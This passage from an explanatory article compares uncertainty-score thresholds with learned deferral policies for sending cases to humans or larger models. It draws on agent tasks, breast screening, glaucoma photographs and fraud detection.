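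The learned rule gained little or nothing when there was no specialist, noise or shift, and it added a risk of overfitting. When the second model had seen 8% of the non-dog images, its strengths were harder to predict, and the rule fitted its training cases closely but did poorly on new ones, even though the network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units.

### Deferring to a larger language model

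An AI agent can also defer at each step of a task. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a smaller language model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over the step when an uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. The best score was the average negative log-probability of the words in the proposed action. Uncertainty in the written reasoning before the action predicted mistakes less well.

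On 400 simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B alone completed 68.3% and the larger GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%. Deferring about 15% of the steps to GPT-5.2 raised the small model's rate to 80.8% and cost $16, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. Deferring steps at random raised the rate to 77.0%, so most of the gain came from using the larger model for some steps. Using the score to choose those steps added about 4 points, which is not much more than the sampling error.

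A larger model isn't always better at handling deferred cases either. On a maze task where the agent saw only part of the grid, Qwen3-80B succeeded in 63% of runs and the larger Qwen3-480B in 22%. Deferring to the larger model would probably have made results worse at any threshold, however well the score identified the smaller model's mistakes.

### Learning a band of scores

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, introduces CoDoC, a system for clinics that falls between thresholding a score and learning when to defer. CoDoC keeps the classifier and its score but learns from past cases which range of scores should go to a clinician.

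One way to learn when to defer is to compare how often the classifier and the clinicians were right at each score. If clinicians did better wherever the predicted probability of cancer was between 0.03 and 0.60, the system would defer those cases and let the classifier decide the rest. As with unequal error costs, no MaxProb threshold could produce this band. Learning a band requires the classifier's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case. It involves fitting far fewer parameters than training a network with its own "defer" output.

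On past breast-screening data from the UK, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, at the same false negative rate, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical setting hypothetical, and the result, like those of the other studies of past screening data, assumes that human decisions would not change. CoDoC also treats all cases with the same score alike. If specialists read sharp images well and blurred ones badly, it cannot separate a sharp image from a blurred one with the same score.

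### Seven methods on glaucoma images

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared the two approaches on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. All seven methods they compared used a ResNet50 network.

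Two of the methods learned when to defer. The one-stage method used the 2024 loss described above. The two-stage method first trained an ensemble, then trained a small network to choose between a diagnosis and "defer" based on the ensemble's outputs and uncertainty.

The other five ranked images by a score. One used the probability from a single network and gave the same order as MaxProb. The other four used the variance of the probability over ten samples from an ensemble, dropout, a Bayesian network or SWAG. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training and draws new weights from that distribution.

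Without deferral, they performed as follows. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on healthy images and the accuracy on glaucoma images, so both classes count equally even though glaucoma is rarer.

| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Healthy images right | Glaucoma images right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 0.735 | 97.6% | 49.4% |
| Single network | 0.810 | 0.735 | 93.8% | 53.2% |
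| SWAG | 0.838 | 0.766 | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 0.674 | 95.8% | 39.0% |
| Dropout | 0.827 | 0.766 | 88.5% | 64.6% |
| Learned, one-stage | 0.836 | 0.746 | 85.0% | 64.3% |
| Learned, two-stage | 0.818 | 0.711 | 98.1% | 44.2% |

(SWAG's two accuracies average 0.777, so its printed balanced accuracy is probably a slip.)

Wundram and Baumgartner then measured balanced accuracy on the images each policy kept, which should rise as the policy defers more. It rose for the single network, the Bayesian network and SWAG. For the two learned methods, it rose at first and then fell, starting at about 15% deferral for one and about 40% for the other. The two-stage method mostly deferred glaucoma images, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Dropout variance did worst among the scores, with accuracy falling steadily as deferral increased.

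The deferral rate was also hard to control with the learned methods. Each rate required training with a new deferral cost, so the researchers trained ten models per method, and slight changes in the cost changed the rate a lot. Many of the uncertainty scores were close to zero, so a small change in the threshold could suddenly defer every case, but setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores would mostly fix that.

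To imitate poor images, the researchers added five levels of blur and of random noise. Blur changed little. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more, while the two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate. For the one-stage method, a lower deferral cost sometimes led to less deferral, when it should lead to more. The researchers ended a test on photographs from a camera absent from training early because no classifier was good enough to be worth pairing with a human, with AUCs from 0.41 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The claim that scores work better on shifted data therefore rests on artificial blur and noise.

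The study's larger limitation for deciding whether to learn a policy is that it contains no human answers. Both learned methods were trained with a fixed penalty for deferring, as if every doctor were equally good on every image, so they could not use the information that distinguishes learned deferral from a score. Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge that the study also covers only one dataset and two learned methods.

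Its measure may also be unfair to the two-stage method, because it has the same weakness as the critical false negative rate. The test set has about 300 glaucoma images, and that classifier misses about 170 of them without deferral. Suppose a policy defers 200 of the 300, and the classifier misses 70 of the remaining 100. Its accuracy on the glaucoma images it keeps falls from 44% to 30%, but the total number missed falls from 170 to 70 if the doctor recognises glaucoma in all 200 deferred images. With the same doctor, deferring 40% of all images at random would still leave about 100 missed. The policy that scores worst on this measure could therefore miss fewer cases than random deferral.

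The poor dropout result here may come from using variance as the score rather than from the dropout passes themselves. In the retinopathy comparison, dropout passes worked well with entropy and MaxProb but much less well with MI. However, the study that found the poor result did not test this explanation by ranking images by the dropout network's average probability.

### Switching policy on unfamiliar cases

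A policy can also combine the two approaches. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that no single policy suits a changing environment, and that the system should switch policies according to its epistemic uncertainty. They apply this to fraud detection, where criminals adapt to whatever the system catches.

*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024), a thesis that is an earlier version of the work, sets out two methods. Both estimate how common cases like the new one were in the training data. The first lowers the model's confidence on unfamiliar cases before learned deferral compares that confidence with the human's expected accuracy. The second tests whether the case is too unusual to belong to any known class. If it is, the case goes straight to a person, and otherwise it goes through learned deferral.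 Both methods account for unequal error costs, allow for missing human answers, and assign cases within each person's capacity.

The switch makes sense because, on an unfamiliar case, a learned policy has to estimate both the human's accuracy and the classifier's from cases of another kind. The switch also uses the epistemic score to detect new kinds of case, which is what MI did best in the earlier tests. Pearson and colleagues report that both methods beat existing ones and gave better-calibrated probabilities. But the thesis used synthetic expert decisions and added noise to the data to imitate change. The switch relies on real fraud analysts doing well on new kinds of fraud, and tests with simulated experts can't show whether they do.

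### Choosing between them

The choice between a threshold and learned deferral usually depends first on the available data. Setting a threshold requires labelled cases, often a few hundred to a few thousand. Learned deferral also requires the human's own answers, and Pearson notes that many methods need every expert's answer to every training case. Those answers contain few mistakes to learn from. For example, a specialist who misgrades 5% of photographs makes about 50 errors in 1,000, spread over four grades and several cameras.

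Prices change more often than classifiers do. When a review becomes more expensive, the clinic can move the cutoff if it uses a score, but a one-stage system has to be retrained. Predicting the grade and the specialist's accuracy separately avoids retraining because neither prediction depends on prices. But if missing disease is worse than raising a false alarm, the system has to predict how often the specialist would make each kind of mistake, not just their overall accuracy, and that takes even more data.

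Learned deferral can account for differences in human error between cases, and a clinic can check in advance whether such differences exist. It can take old cases with both a specialist's grade and an independent true grade, group them by MaxProb score, and compare the specialist's error rate within each group across cameras, image quality and predicted grade. If the rates are similar, a threshold is enough. If they differ, as in the earlier example of sharp and blurred images, the clinic can subtract a predicted human error from the score without changing the classifier. A fully learned system should have to outperform this simple correction on new cases with the same number of reviews.

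A new camera can disrupt either kind of policy, because both depend on the classifier's output. The clinic can return its specialists' workload to its previous level within days by recomputing a percentile cutoff, which needs no labels, but this does not restore accuracy. A learned policy also includes an estimate of how well people read images from the old camera, and correcting it requires new human answers on images with known grades.
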